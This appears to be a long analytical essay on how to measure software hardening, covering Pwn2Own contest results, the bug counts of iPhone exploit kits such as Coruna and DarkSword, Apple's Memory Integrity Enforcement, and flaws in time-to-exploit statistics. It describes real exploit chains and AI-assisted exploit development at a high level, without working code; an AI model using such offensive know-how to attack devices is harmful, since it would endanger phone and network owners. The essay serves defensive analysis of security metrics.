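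Finally, the number of slots limits the number of successes. For its October 2026 contest in Ireland, ZDI closed registration after 80 entries or on October 1, whichever came first; the previous year's rules set only a date. More than 60 entries reached the schedule, according to Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Ireland 2026* (2026), so the cap may not have kept anyone out. If it does in future, the number of successful attacks will stop rising even if the products become easier to break.

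### Reading a win, a failure and an empty category

A win is the best evidence the contest produces, because it proves that a working exploit existed for a patched browser on a known date and that someone was willing to give it up for a known amount. Orange Tsai's result comes close to the upper bound that Schechter described, and puts the cost of breaking Edge in May 2026 at no more than roughly $175,000. As with kernelCTF, the bound is loose, because DEVCORE also got publicity and the overall title.

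A failed attempt is weak evidence that a product is secure. Eight attempts failed in Berlin, and in five of those cases somebody else broke the same product there. Stephen Fewer of Rapid7 failed against Microsoft SharePoint on Friday, and a DEVCORE researcher broke it with two bugs on Saturday. One team failed against VMware's ESXi server software a few hours before another won $200,000 for breaking it. The other three products were Safari, an Oracle database and Firefox, which ggwhyp had already broken.

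The failure of two proven experts to exploit Safari is some evidence of its strength, but they had presumably found a flaw, or they would not have registered. An exploit that works one time in ten would probably fail on stage, where it gets three tries, but a criminal could use it against a thousand people and break into about a hundred of their computers. Reliability adds to the cost of an exploit, so a mitigation that makes most attempts crash does raise the attacker's costs. But a contest result doesn't show whether an exploit failed because of such a mitigation, the contestant's bad luck, or a mistake in the setup.

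An empty category is the weakest evidence of the three because it doesn't show whether anybody looked for a flaw. Nobody entered the Chrome category in May 2026, but less than three months later XBOW had built the chain that Dolan-Gavitt described. XBOW's tools may have improved in between, but even if the chain had been ready in time, Google's higher reward would have been a good reason to skip Pwn2Own.

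### The missing figure is preparation time

ZDI requires winners to submit a paper covering the versions affected, the steps to run the exploit, the techniques and the faulty code, but it does not ask how long the exploit took to build. If it published these times, readers could compare its results between browsers and years. The known times come from anecdotes. Dino Dai Zovi found and exploited the winning flaw in one night in 2007. Miller's "many days" in 2009 may mean that Safari had become harder to hack, or that Dai Zovi had been lucky.

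Averaging only the winners' hours would be misleading, because it leaves out the teams that failed. Suppose ten teams try to break Chrome. Two succeed, after 300 and 500 hours, and the other eight give up after 400 hours each. The winners' average is 400 hours, but the ten teams together spent 4,000 hours on two exploits, or 2,000 hours per exploit. Google then hardens Chrome, and the next year ten teams spend 400 hours each but only one succeeds. The winners' average is still 400 hours, although the effort per exploit has doubled to 4,000 hours. Dividing all teams' hours by the number of successes is the usual way to estimate the mean effort in Littlewood and colleagues' exponential model.

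ZDI would therefore need to collect the following from everyone who registers, including those who fail, withdraw or get no slot:

- the hours each person worked, with the time spent finding the flaws separate from the time spent making the exploit reliable
- each person's earlier experience with the target, and any code or techniques reused from previous exploits
- the tools used, including the AI models and what it cost to run them
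- how often the finished exploit worked in the contestant's own tests
- the reason for any withdrawal, such as a vendor's patch, an unstable exploit or a better offer.

Most of this would be fairly easy to collect, since contestants already fill in a questionnaire when they register, but getting honest answers would be harder. A consultant might claim to have broken Safari in a weekend because it sounds impressive, and a firm that sells exploits might not want customers to know how little work its exploits took. ZDI could remove some of the temptation to misreport by publishing the figures as totals for each browser, without names.

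The largest gap in the data is the teams that give up before registering, because ZDI never hears from them. ZDI could recruit some teams in advance and pay them to log their hours whether or not they find anything, much as the Chalmers researchers did with their students. Contestants who return every year would be especially useful, since their skill changes less than the make-up of the field. Yan and Bochin have competed in three successive spring contests, but their logs would be less informative than if they had attacked the same browser each time, because they attacked Chrome and Edge in the first, Firefox in the second and Safari in the third.

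## How many bugs an attack on a phone or browser needs

Pwn2Own's results do include one measure of an attack's difficulty, the number of bugs in a winning exploit. One bug was enough to win in 2007, and Orange Tsai needed four to break Edge in 2026. Defenders cite longer chains of bugs as evidence that phones and browsers are getting harder to attack. This is reasonable, because vendors designed several defences to make attackers find another bug. But two iPhone exploit kits that Google's analysts described in March 2026 contain chains of about the same length for versions of iOS from 2019 to 2025, even though Apple kept adding defences throughout that period.

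### What each defence adds

An attack through a web page usually begins with a flaw in the browser that lets the page read and overwrite memory it should not touch. On a phone with no other defences, that could be enough to take over the device. Each of these defences gives the attacker another problem to solve:

- Pointer authentication, which Apple introduced with its A12 chip in 2018, stops an attacker who can overwrite memory from simply redirecting the program.
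- The sandbox keeps an attacker who has taken over the web-page process from reading the owner's messages. Safari has more than one layer of sandboxing, and an attacker may have to escape twice.
- The kernel limits even programs outside the sandbox, so an attacker usually still needs a flaw in it to get at everything on the phone.
- Page protection guards the records of which memory may hold runnable code. It is meant to stop even an attacker who controls the kernel from running unapproved programs.

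The number of bugs also depends on how the attacker reaches the phone. In June 2026 researchers disclosed a flaw in the USB hardware of iPhones with A12 and A13 chips (Gangwar 2026, *Your aging iPhone might be vulnerable to a flaw Apple can't patch*). An attacker who can plug a cable into the phone can combine this flaw with a mistake in the firmware's configuration to take control of startup before iOS loads. This attack doesn't go through the browser or its sandbox, so a phone that takes four or five bugs to break into from a web page may take only two over a cable.

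Some of the most useful mitigations reduce the share of bugs an attacker can use without increasing the number an attack needs. In iOS 15, Apple changed how the kernel arranges its memory, which made most memory bugs much harder to exploit. An attacker still needs a kernel bug, but fewer of the bugs she finds are usable. If each kernel bug costs $40,000 to find and half of them are usable, a usable one costs $80,000 on average. If a mitigation leaves only one in ten usable, the average cost rises to $400,000.

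### Coruna and DarkSword

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes a kit of 23 exploits, which form five full chains and cover iOS 13.0 (September 2019) to iOS 17.2.1 (December 2023). Five of the exploits attack the browser, five bypass pointer authentication, two escape the sandbox, six attack the kernel and five bypass page protection. The kit checks a visitor's iPhone model and iOS version and picks the matching exploits, so it never uses all 23 on one phone.

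DarkSword, the other kit, uses six vulnerabilities against iOS 18.4 to 18.7, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026). Two of the six are alternative ways into the browser for different iOS versions, so an attack on any one phone uses five.

The version ranges that Google published for each exploit make it possible to work out the shortest chain for a particular phone.

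| iOS version | Kit | Browser | Pointer authentication | Sandbox | Kernel | Page protection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Coruna | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 14.2 | Coruna | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 15.5 | Coruna | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 16.5 | Coruna | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 17.2 | Coruna | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 18.4 | DarkSword | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 18.6 | DarkSword | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

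These iPhone chains did not get longer over six years, even though the new memory protections in iOS 15 and iOS 17 probably made the phone harder to attack. Chain length therefore seems to be a poor measure of hardening. The chains may not be typical, because they include only those that Google caught and all of them start in the browser. But they are among the few real iPhone chains that outsiders can compare over several years.

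Coruna's two sandbox escapes work only on versions of iOS 16. On the other versions, attackers may have been able to reach the kernel flaw from inside the sandbox, in which case a single bug let them both escape the sandbox and compromise the kernel. Google may also have missed an exploit, because its analysis was unfinished.

DarkSword doesn't need to bypass page protection because its developers wrote the whole chain in JavaScript, the language of web pages, and never had to run unapproved programs. Google's analysts note that connecting JavaScript to the rest of the phone took more sophistication. The developers needed one fewer bug but did more engineering, and the number of bugs doesn't show whether this made the chain cheaper.

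### How the kits spread

Coruna was already old when Google captured parts of it from a customer of a surveillance company in February 2025. The browser flaw Google recovered had been a zero-day, but Apple had patched it thirteen months earlier. Ars Technica's *Feds take notice of iOS vulnerabilities exploited under mysterious circumstances* (2026) reports that Apple had patched all of Coruna's flaws by the time Google saw attackers using the kit. Two of the flaws dated back to Operation Triangulation, a campaign against iPhones that the security firm Kaspersky discovered in 2023.

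That summer a suspected Russian espionage group put the same kit on hacked Ukrainian websites. By the end of the year, a group in China had set up fake finance sites, including a copy of a cryptocurrency exchange, and was using the kit to steal from the wallets of people who visited them on an iPhone. Google Threat Intelligence Group could not establish how the kit had changed hands, but suspected an active market in "second hand" exploits. Some press reports have linked Coruna to the Trenchant thefts, but nobody has confirmed it.

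DarkSword was newer, and attackers used three of its six flaws as zero-days. Google reported the flaws in late 2025, but Apple didn't finish patching them until iOS 26.3. At least three groups were using the chain within about two months. In November 2025 one group targeted people in Saudi Arabia through a fake Snapchat site, and customers of the Turkish surveillance vendor PARS Defense used the chain in Turkey and later in Malaysia. By December, the suspected Russian group that had used Coruna was using DarkSword against Ukrainians.

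Running a five-bug chain evidently takes much less skill than building one, because some of these users do not seem to have understood the exploits they had. The group behind the Saudi campaign sent some phones an exploit for the wrong version of iOS. A comment in the Russian group's code suggests the group didn't know whether one of the checks was still necessary.

By May 2026 both kits had leaked, according to Calif, the security firm whose researcher had beaten Google's hardened kernel. Attacking an iPhone that still runs iOS 18.5 costs almost nothing for anyone who gets hold of DarkSword, even though the chain has as many bugs as it did when governments were paying for it.

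### Apple's test of Memory Integrity Enforcement

Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* describes the defence the company introduced with the iPhone 17 in September 2025. Apple had noticed that the known spyware chains against iOS all exploit memory flaws, and that attackers can usually replace one such flaw with another. The company worked for five years on a way to stop most of them at once.

The chip assigns a secret tag to each small block of memory, and a program can use a block only if it has the matching tag. A program that runs past the end of its own block reaches a neighbouring block with a different tag. The system also changes a block's tag when it reuses the memory, so a program can't go back to a block it has released. If the tags don't match, the phone can shut the program down. The protection covers the kernel and more than 70 other processes.

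Apple's attack team tested the design from 2020 to 2025, first on paper, then in simulations and finally on prototype chips. The team tried to rebuild chains that attackers had used against iPhones, substituting new bugs for those that no longer worked. The developers of those chains had never faced the new defence, so the team also picked recent vulnerabilities that seemed most likely to survive it and worked through every way of exploiting them. Apple says the team could not rebuild any of the chains, and has published a chart showing the steps at which the defence stops six real chains. A few kinds of flaw survive, such as an overflow that stays inside a single block, but Apple calls them extremely rare.

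Apple's test is better evidence of hardening than a bug count because it checked whether whole attacks still worked. The attackers also had inside knowledge of the design, which makes their failure more convincing. But Apple chose the chains, employed the attackers and published no hours or costs, so the results don't show how much more an attack now costs. Six failed reconstructions also provide little evidence about attacks that don't depend on memory flaws, such as Orange Tsai's use of logic bugs against Edge.

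In May 2026 Calif, an outside team, announced the first public exploit to get past the defence in the kernel of a Mac, on Apple's M5 chip. One of its researchers found the bugs on April 25, and the team had a working exploit by May 1, with help from Mythos Preview, an AI model from Anthropic. The exploit used two vulnerabilities and gave full control to someone who could already run programs on the Mac as an ordinary user. It therefore corresponds to only the kernel step of an iPhone chain.

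Blazakis, Dang and Maine (2026) published both flaws in *Apple MIE Exploitation Challenge* after Apple had fixed them, and invited others to build their own exploits. As with Google's hardened kernel, teams that start from known bugs can spend most of their effort on getting past the mitigations. Measuring how much of that work Memory Integrity Enforcement adds would require a second group to exploit the same bugs on a Mac without it. If the first group took 200 hours on average and the second took 40, the defence would have added 160 hours for those bugs. It would probably add more for most other bugs, because Blazakis and colleagues consider this pair especially powerful.

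The iPhone went longer without a public break. In October 2026 Calif demonstrated a jailbreak of an iPhone 18 Pro at a conference in Paris. Jailbreaking a phone means removing the maker's restrictions to gain full control. WinFuture's *iOS 27-Hack* (2026) reported that the jailbreak survived a restart, which nobody had shown on a current iPhone since iOS 9. Calif had again used AI models. iTnews' *Apple rains on MIE-bypassing iPhone jailbreak parade with iOS update* reported that the researchers had got past the memory protection and that Apple had responded with an update. AppleBülteni's *Calif, iPhone Duo’da iOS 27.1 jailbreak’ini satış günü gösterdi* (2026) reported that Calif also broke the new iPhone Duo on the day it went on sale.

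On November 3, Calif demonstrated an attack on an iPhone 18 Pro in Lockdown Mode, using a PDF sent over AirDrop, Apple's wireless file-sharing feature. *Blockierungsmodus geknackt* (Rechsteiner, 2026) reports that Calif kept control of the phone after updating it to iOS 27.2. Calif attacked the phone before the update, so this doesn't prove that the same PDF would work on a phone already running iOS 27.2.

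These results neither contradict nor confirm Apple's promise, which was only that attacks would become "significantly more expensive". The first public iPhone bypass came about thirteen months after the defence, but it could have taken a year of hard work or a few weeks by a team that had been busy with other things. Calif has published a development time only for the Mac, where getting from finding the bugs to a polished exploit took about five days.

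### Longer chains can be cheaper

Even an accurate count of bugs would be a poor guide to what an attack costs, because bugs differ so much in price. Three $50,000 bugs cost $150,000 in total, a quarter of the price of one $600,000 bug.

Hardening can even make a chain shorter. For example, an attacker might be able to buy a sandbox escape for $200,000 and a kernel exploit for $300,000, or pay $900,000 for a rare kernel exploit that works from inside the sandbox. She would buy the first two, for a total of $500,000. If Apple then closed off the sandbox escapes, she would have to buy the rare exploit. This part of the chain would cost her $400,000 more, but she would need one bug instead of two.

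A count also doesn't measure how reliable each step is. If each of five steps works 90% of the time, the whole chain works 59% of the time. A mitigation that cuts one step to 30% brings the chain down to about 20% without changing the number of steps. An attacker who can't risk a visible crash might then not use the chain.

Attackers also reuse parts of a chain. One of Coruna's kernel exploits works on every version from iOS 15.2 to 17.2.1, while covering that range takes four different browser exploits. Apple fixed one of DarkSword's two browser flaws in iOS 18.6. To attack that version or later, the developers needed a different browser flaw but could reuse the other four flaws in the chain. At $400,000 per exploit, the first five-bug chain costs $2 million and the second costs another $400,000.

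Apple claims that with its new defence, breaking one step now often ruins the whole strategy, and attackers can't reuse most of the other parts. If that is right, recovering from a patch in this example could cost as much as $2 million, up from $400,000. The replacement chain would still have five bugs, so its length wouldn't reflect the increase. The share of a chain's parts that survive a patch would be a better measure, but outsiders can work it out only for kits that analysts have caught at several stages.

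The cost per victim depends on how many people the attacker can use the chain against. When Apple introduced the new defence, it wrote that spyware chains cost millions of dollars and that attackers used them against very few people. It also said iPhones had never suffered a successful widespread malware attack. A few months later, the Chinese group was using Coruna on anyone who visited its sites with a vulnerable iPhone. The security firm iVerify estimated that this campaign may have infected at least 42,000 phones. Even if the group had paid $7 million for the kit, which is Crowdfense's top offer for a new iPhone chain, the cost would have been about $167 per phone. It presumably paid far less for exploits that Apple had already patched. As Schechter and Smith's formula for the thief predicts, a chain that costs too much to use for robbing one person can still be profitable when used on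 thousands.

### Did attackers move to easier targets?

If phones and browsers have become too expensive to attack, some attackers should have moved to other targets. Google's threat analysts counted 90 zero-days exploited in 2025, and 43 of them (48%) were in enterprise products. These include the firewalls and remote-access systems that companies use to protect their networks. A single bug in such a product can be enough to let an attacker in, so a growing share of enterprise zero-days might mean that attackers are giving up on harder targets.

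The shift was small, however. Google first reported 75 zero-days for 2024, of which 33 (44%) were in enterprise products. If that share had held in 2025, Google would have found about 40 enterprise zero-days, only three fewer than it did. Attackers did not abandon other products, where the number rose from 42 to 47.

Google counts vulnerabilities, not attacks, so the longer chains needed for phones can inflate their share of the total. Five iPhone chains with four zero-days each would add 20 to the count, the same as 20 firewall exploits that need one bug each, even though there are four times as many firewall exploits. If Apple then forced attackers to find a fifth bug for each chain, the iPhone figure would rise to 25, and a successful defence would look like growing interest in iPhones. Reusing bugs from older chains can lower the count, since a patched flaw no longer counts as a zero-day.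 DarkSword needs five bugs to compromise a phone, but the whole kit adds only three zero-days to the count.

The count also leaves out anything nobody has detected. If more companies examine their firewalls after break-ins, the enterprise figure will rise even if attackers do nothing new.

Even a real shift would not show that phones had become more secure. Suppose a team can build a phone exploit for $1.5 million and sell it for $3 million, or build a firewall exploit for $200,000 and sell it for $1 million. The team works on phones because the profit is $1.5 million rather than $800,000. If hardening raises the cost of building the phone exploit to $2.5 million, the profit drops to $500,000 and the team switches to firewalls. But the team would also switch if phones stayed the same and ransomware gangs began paying $2 million for firewall exploits.

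Many attackers can't switch. A government that wants to read one journalist's messages has little use for a flaw in a company's firewall. A rising enterprise share may mean that more attackers who want to get into companies have become active, while those who spy on individuals carry on as before.

The case for hardening would be stronger if the same teams had stopped building phone exploits while buyers still wanted them at the old price. An exploit firm's records could show this if they listed the projects it started, what each cost and why it abandoned some. Google's yearly counts lack this information because they cover only exploits that attackers finished and used.

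## Time-to-exploit, from 63 days to minus seven

Analysts also measure how fast attackers work by time-to-exploit, the number of days between a vulnerability's patch or disclosure and its first known use in a real attack. The number is negative if the attack came first. Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, put the average at 63 days for 2018–19 and at minus seven for 2025. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, takes the 2025 figure to mean that "exploitation is routinely occurring before a patch is even released".

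If hardening software makes exploits slower to build, time-to-exploit should rise. It has instead fallen by 70 days, but much of that fall may come from changes in what Mandiant counted.

### What Mandiant counted

| Period | Mean time-to-exploit | Flaws analysed | First exploited before a patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 63 days | 60 | 58% |
| 2020 to early 2021 | 44 days | – | – |
| 2021–22 | 32 days | 246 | 62% |
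| 2023 | 5 days | 138 | 70% |
| 2024 | −1 day | – | – |
| 2025 | −7 days (estimate) | – | – |

Pernet's *Threat Actors Are Exploiting Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever* lists the averages up to 2023, and Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* adds the last two. The 2021–22 sample size comes from SoS-VO's *Time-To-Exploit*.

Mandiant chose its samples in different ways. *Think Fast* (Metrick, Semrau and Sadayappan, 2020) describes the first, which contained 60 flaws that attackers had exploited, or that had received a number in the public catalogue CVE, between January 2018 and September 2019. It therefore included at least two older flaws, numbered in 2010 and 2012, that attackers first exploited during those months. The samples for 2021–22 and 2023 contain only flaws disclosed in those years.

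Two old flaws can dominate the average time-to-exploit. If attackers took eight years to exploit one and six to exploit the other, the delays total about 5,100 days. Across 60 flaws, that adds 85 days to the average, which is more than the 63 days reported. Either Mandiant left these cases out of the average, or they were offset by zero-days exploited long before their patches. A sample of flaws disclosed in 2023 can't contain an eight-year delay, so part of the drop from 63 days to five may come from the change in the sample.

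Mandiant's five-day average for 2023 also leaves out 15 flaws with unusually long delays, according to prog.world's *Zero-day vulnerabilities in real attacks*, a translated summary of the report. With those flaws included, the average was 47 days. The comparison with earlier years is fair only if Mandiant removed their outliers too. If the 32 days for 2021–22 include outliers, the matching figure for 2023 is 47, and time-to-exploit rose that year.

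The 47-day figure also makes it unclear how Mandiant counted zero-days. The 2023 sample had 41 n-days, flaws first exploited after a patch. By Pernet's account, attackers exploited 23 of them within a month and 39 within six months. Even if attackers had waited until the last day of each period, and had exploited the other two only when the report came out in October 2024, the delays would total about 5,000 days. That averages 36 days across all 138 flaws in the sample, so the average could not have reached 47 if zero-days counted as zero or less. Mandiant may have counted days before a patch as positive numbers, averaged only some of the flaws, or counted from disclosure. The averages for 2024 and 2025 are negative, so they must count days before a patch as negative numbers. The definition may therefore have changed between 2023 and 2024.

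Accounts of the series disagree about the starting date too. Pernet measures from the patch and SoS-VO from public disclosure. In the first sample, the patch came out about nine days after disclosure on average, although for 59% of the flaws both came on the same day. Switching starting dates could therefore move the average by about nine days, more than the drop from 2024 to 2025. The difference can be much larger for a single flaw. One Windows flaw became public in December 2018, and Microsoft patched it in May 2019. An attack in January 2019 would count as roughly a month after disclosure or four months before the patch.

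Kutscher measures the 2025 figure from the patch's release and calls it an estimate. Neither Kutscher's announcement nor the executive edition of Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives the number of flaws the estimate is based on.

### How an average becomes negative

The average can be minus seven even if attackers exploit most flaws after the patch. Suppose they exploit ten flaws in a year, seven of them five days after the patch and three of them 35 days before it. The average is (7 × 5 − 3 × 35) / 10 = −7 days. Suppose that in the previous year they exploited nine flaws five days after the patch and one 35 days before it, for an average of (9 × 5 − 35) / 10 = +1 day. The average dropped by eight days, although attackers were exactly as fast as before once a patch was out. The median, or middle value, is five days in both years.

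Mandiant's data look rather like this example. In 2018–19, attackers exploited 12% of all flaws in the first week after the patch and another 15% in the rest of the first month. Only 42% of the flaws were n-days, so they exploited about 29% of the n-days within a week and 64% within a month. In 2023, the figures were 29% and 56%. Attackers were apparently no faster after a patch than in 2018–19, while the published average fell from 63 days to five. The first sample had only about 25 n-days, so a modest change could have gone unnoticed.

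In general, let *z* be the share of flaws that attackers exploit before the patch, *b* the average number of days by which they beat it, and *a* the average delay for the other flaws. The mean is

(1 − *z*)*a* − *zb*.

Only *a* measures how fast attackers move once a patch is out. The lead *b* depends partly on defenders, because it ends when someone notices the attack and the vendor releases a fix. If vendors take ten days longer to patch the three zero-days in the example, the average falls from −7 to −10. If defenders catch those attacks 20 days sooner, the average rises to −1.

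Hardening can also lower the average time-to-exploit. If a new mitigation makes four of the seven n-days too expensive to exploit but does not stop the three zero-days, attackers exploit six flaws instead of ten. Three are at five days and three at −35, so the average falls by eight days to −15.

It is unclear which part of the formula drove the recent decline. Zero-days do not seem to have become more numerous. *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends* (matthewnichols, 2024) reports 97 in the 2023 sample, Google Threat Intelligence Group counted 90 for 2025, and the yearly total has stayed between 60 and 100 for five years. If zero-days have not increased, the drop from five days to minus seven needs another explanation. The sample may have contained fewer n-days, attackers may have used zero-days for longer before a patch, or the method may have changed.

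Even a clear rise or fall in the number of zero-days would be hard to interpret, because improvements and setbacks in security can each raise or lower it. The count fell from 69 in 2021 to 41 in 2022, but Google (2023) warned that it "can't tell us much about the state of security".

### Late exploits, vague dates and new products

Averages for recent years also leave out flaws that attackers haven't exploited yet, so they can understate the delay. For example, attackers might eventually exploit 100 of this year's flaws, 60 of them after ten days and 40 after two years. An analyst who looks soon after the year ends sees only the first 60 and reports an average of ten days. Three years later, the average for the same year's flaws is 298 days.

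CPO Magazine's *Mandiant* reports that in earlier years attackers took more than six months to exploit at least a quarter of the flaws, but they took that long with only two n-days in the 2023 sample. Attackers may have become less interested in old flaws, but they had also had less than two years to exploit the ones from 2023. A fairer comparison would count only attacks within the same follow-up period, such as 180 days, for every year's flaws.

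Better detection also lowers the average time-to-exploit. A firewall owner who once noticed an attack only after the patch may now find traces from two weeks before it, so the flaw is recorded as a zero-day instead of an n-day. CPO Magazine suggests that better detection may explain part of the jump in zero-days in 2023.

The dates are also imprecise. Mandiant uses the date of the first reported exploitation. When a report gives only a period, such as "Q2 2023", it assumes the latest plausible date, so an attack on April 3 would count as June 30, almost three months late. If victims begin to publish exact dates, the average falls even if attackers are no faster. Mandiant calls its figures conservative for this reason. That is fair for a single year, but the size of the error can change from one year to the next.

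Time-to-exploit depends partly on when vendors choose to announce a flaw. TechTarget reported that Rapid7, a security company with its own time-to-exploit series, had trouble calculating the figure because vendors define "public" and "disclosed" differently. A vendor might release a fix on March 1 without mentioning the flaw, then announce the flaw on March 22. If an attacker studies the update and strikes on March 11, time-to-exploit is ten days counted from the fix and minus eleven counted from the announcement.

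The mix of products has changed too. Mandiant found exploited flaws from 25 vendors in 2018 and 56 in 2023, while the combined share of Microsoft, Google and Apple fell from about half to 40%. The flaws Mandiant saw most often in its 2025 investigations were zero-days in business software from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft, which fits the modest shift to enterprise products in Google's counts. Such a shift can move the average time-to-exploit even if the products don't change. For example, if phone flaws average +20 days and firewall flaws −20, the overall average drops from +12 to −4 when phones go from 80% of the sample to 40%.

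### The Zero Day Clock

The most dramatic series comes from the Zero Day Clock, a website whose call to action has many well-known signatories. Its *Methodology* gives the following figures as of May 2026. The means exclude the highest and lowest 5% of values.

| Year in CVE number | Median days | Mean days | Exploited flaws | Exploited by disclosure day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 771 | 830 | 273 | 19% |
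| 2019 | 485 | 613 | 295 | 22% |
| 2020 | 231 | 487 | 359 | 23% |
| 2021 | 68 | 304 | 486 | 31% |
| 2022 | 68 | 263 | 450 | 34% |
| 2023 | 5.3 | 127 | 505 | 42% |
| 2024 | 0.5 | 53 | 620 | 48% |
| 2025 | 0.0 | 21 | 483 | 54% |
| 2026 (part) | 0.0 | 2.4 | 44 | 68% |

The site measures time-to-exploit from the date a flaw appears in the US National Vulnerability Database to the earliest date in its exploit sources. These sources include two catalogues of exploited flaws, one from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and one from the company VulnCheck. CISA's catalogue gives the date the agency listed each flaw, which can be long after the first attack.

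CISA only opened its catalogue in November 2021, and that late start is enough to create a steep decline in measured time-to-exploit. A flaw published on June 1, 2018, and exploited the next day would appear to have taken about 1,250 days to exploit if the only available date were its listing in the new catalogue. For flaws published in June 2019, 2020 and 2021 and exploited just as quickly, the figures would be about 885, 520 and 155 days. The Clock's medians for those four years also fall steeply, from 771 days to 68.

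For flaws from before 2022, the site looks for earlier dates in a VulnCheck database of exploit code. This reduces the error but introduces another, because these are the code's publication dates rather than the dates of its first use in an attack.

The catalogue's opening date should matter much less for flaws published since 2022, but their median still fell from 68 days to zero. Attackers may well have become faster, but newer flaws have also had less time to be exploited late, which lowers the median and affects the last column too. The share of flaws exploited by disclosure day rose from 48% in 2024 to 54% in 2025 because the total number of flaws fell faster, from 620 to 483, than the number exploited by disclosure day, which fell from about 298 to 261. The 2025 share will drop if attackers start exploiting more of that year's flaws in later years.

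Brian Martin, writing as Jericho, criticised the site in a March 2026 blog post, *Zero Day Clock*. He liked the idea of the project but thought its chart showed "more of a data skew than anything else". He pointed out that one page of the site measured time-to-exploit up to confirmed exploitation, while another measured it up to when an exploit became available. He also objected that almost nobody was systematically recording exploited flaws in 2018, so the early years aren't comparable with the later ones.

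Martin's main complaint was that the Clock takes disclosure dates from CVE records, which may appear long after a flaw becomes public. He cites a flaw in the mail program Sendmail that became public in 1983 and has a CVE number from 1999. A shorter gap can also create a false zero-day. If a vendor announces and patches a flaw on March 1, attackers use it on March 10, and the CVE record appears on March 20, the Clock dates the attack ten days before disclosure instead of nine days after it.

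Martin compared the site's count of 320 zero-days for 2024 with 89 in VulnDB, the commercial database he works on. Google's first count, 75, was much closer to his. Part of the gap arises because the Clock also counts flaws attacked on the day of disclosure. Martin's employer sells more detailed dates, so he has an interest in the argument. He conceded that he could hardly prove his case without the site's raw data, but anyone can check his point about CVE dates.

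In February 2026 Zero Day Clock still counted sample code on GitHub as an exploit, but it had stopped by the time Martin wrote. By May it had published instructions for reproducing its figures from public sources, which partly meets his request for openness. The instructions still use the database's publication date as the disclosure date, so they do not resolve his main objection. An audit in May confirmed that the calculations gave the expected results, but it did not check the dates against the original announcements.

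The site also fits an exponential curve to its yearly medians, and forecasts a median of one minute by 2028. Martin doubted that forecast. A declining exponential curve shrinks by the same proportion each year, so if it is fitted to any steep decline, it will eventually predict minutes and then seconds, even when the decline comes partly from when a catalogue opened.

### Independent measurements

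*The CVE Wayback Machine* (Pauley, Barford and McDaniel, 2023) avoids catalogue dates by using attacks recorded as they arrived. The recordings came from DScope, a set of servers (a "network telescope") that offer no real service and log any traffic sent to them. DScope ran about 300 servers at a time in Amazon's cloud and replaced each one after about ten minutes. It collected traffic at five million addresses between March 2021 and March 2023.

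The researchers kept the traffic and later searched it for attacks on flaws published during those two years, so they could find attacks that came before publication. They removed flaws for which the search had produced false alarms, which left 63.

For 90% of these flaws, the first attack came after publication. Most of the other first attacks came long before it, some by hundreds of days. Pauley and colleagues think some of these were accidents, in which attackers aiming at other software sent something that also worked against the unknown flaw. One such accident 300 days before publication would lower the average across 63 flaws by almost five days.

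The study also indicates how late CISA's dates can be. Of the 63 flaws, 44 were in the agency's catalogue, and DScope had recorded attacks on half of those 44 more than 30 days before CISA listed them. DScope can be late too, since CISA listed 41% of them before DScope saw an attack.

DScope's 10% is compatible with Mandiant's finding that attackers exploited 70% of the 2023 flaws before a patch was available. DScope detects attackers who scan the internet for any vulnerable server and would miss a spy who uses a zero-day against one chosen company. Mandiant learns about many such attacks from its investigations. Each result is reasonable for its own group of attackers, but neither is an average for all attackers.

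Time-to-exploit figures depend heavily on which flaws are counted and which average is used. Rapid7's *Decoding the Accelerated Cyber Attack Cycle* (2026) measures the time from a flaw's publication to its listing in CISA's catalogue. Between 2024 and 2025 the median fell from 8.5 days to 5.0 and the mean from 61.0 to 28.5. The 2024 mean was about seven times the median because a few very late listings pulled it up. The fall in both is better evidence of a real change than a fall in the mean alone. But it may reflect CISA listing flaws sooner rather than attackers exploiting them sooner.

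Rapid7 (2023) looked at 50 notable flaws and attacks from 2022 and found a median of one day, with 56% of the flaws exploited within a week of disclosure. The company's older series, which includes this figure, used a different method, so the higher figure of 8.5 days for 2024 doesn't show that attackers became slower. The mean in the older series had fallen from 42 days in 2020 to 12 in 2021, which SC Media's *Vulnerability exploitation accelerates* attributes to an increase in zero-day attacks.

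That increase did not continue steadily. In Rapid7's *2024 Attack Intelligence Report* (2024), the zero-day share of flaws behind new widespread threats was 52% in 2021, then dipped before reaching 53% in 2023 and early 2024.

### Patching speed and difficulty

Time-to-exploit is most useful for deciding how quickly to install patches, though for that purpose the whole range of delays is more informative than an average such as five days or minus seven. If the n-days of 2023 are a guide, an organisation that takes a week to patch such flaws will still be exposed when the first attacks arrive in 29% of cases, and one that takes a month will be exposed in 56%.

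Baker (2021), in *The Flaw of Averages in Averaging Flaws*, reached a similar conclusion from 473 exploited flaws. He looked at the order of events such as the patch, the first public exploit code and the first attack. Only 16% of the flaws followed the most common order. A defender who relied on the average and planned on a month between a patch and the release of exploit code would be too late about two thirds of the time.

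Time-to-exploit measures only when the first attack happens, so patching can still stop later attackers even when the figure is negative. According to Help Net Security, at least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint server before the July 2025 patch, and three more began afterwards. A company that patched immediately could have kept out those three. Pauley and colleagues found the same pattern on a larger scale. Detection rules that could block the attack existed before the first attack for only 56% of the flaws they studied, but before 95% of individual attacks.

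Time-to-exploit is a much weaker measure of how hard a product is to break. Pernet describes two flaws from 2023. One, in the WooCommerce Payments plugin for online shops, let an attacker in with a single specially written line in a web request. The other, in Fortinet's network software, required an attacker to corrupt memory reliably on systems with several protections. The Fortinet exploit was far harder to build, yet attackers first used each flaw about three to four months after disclosure.

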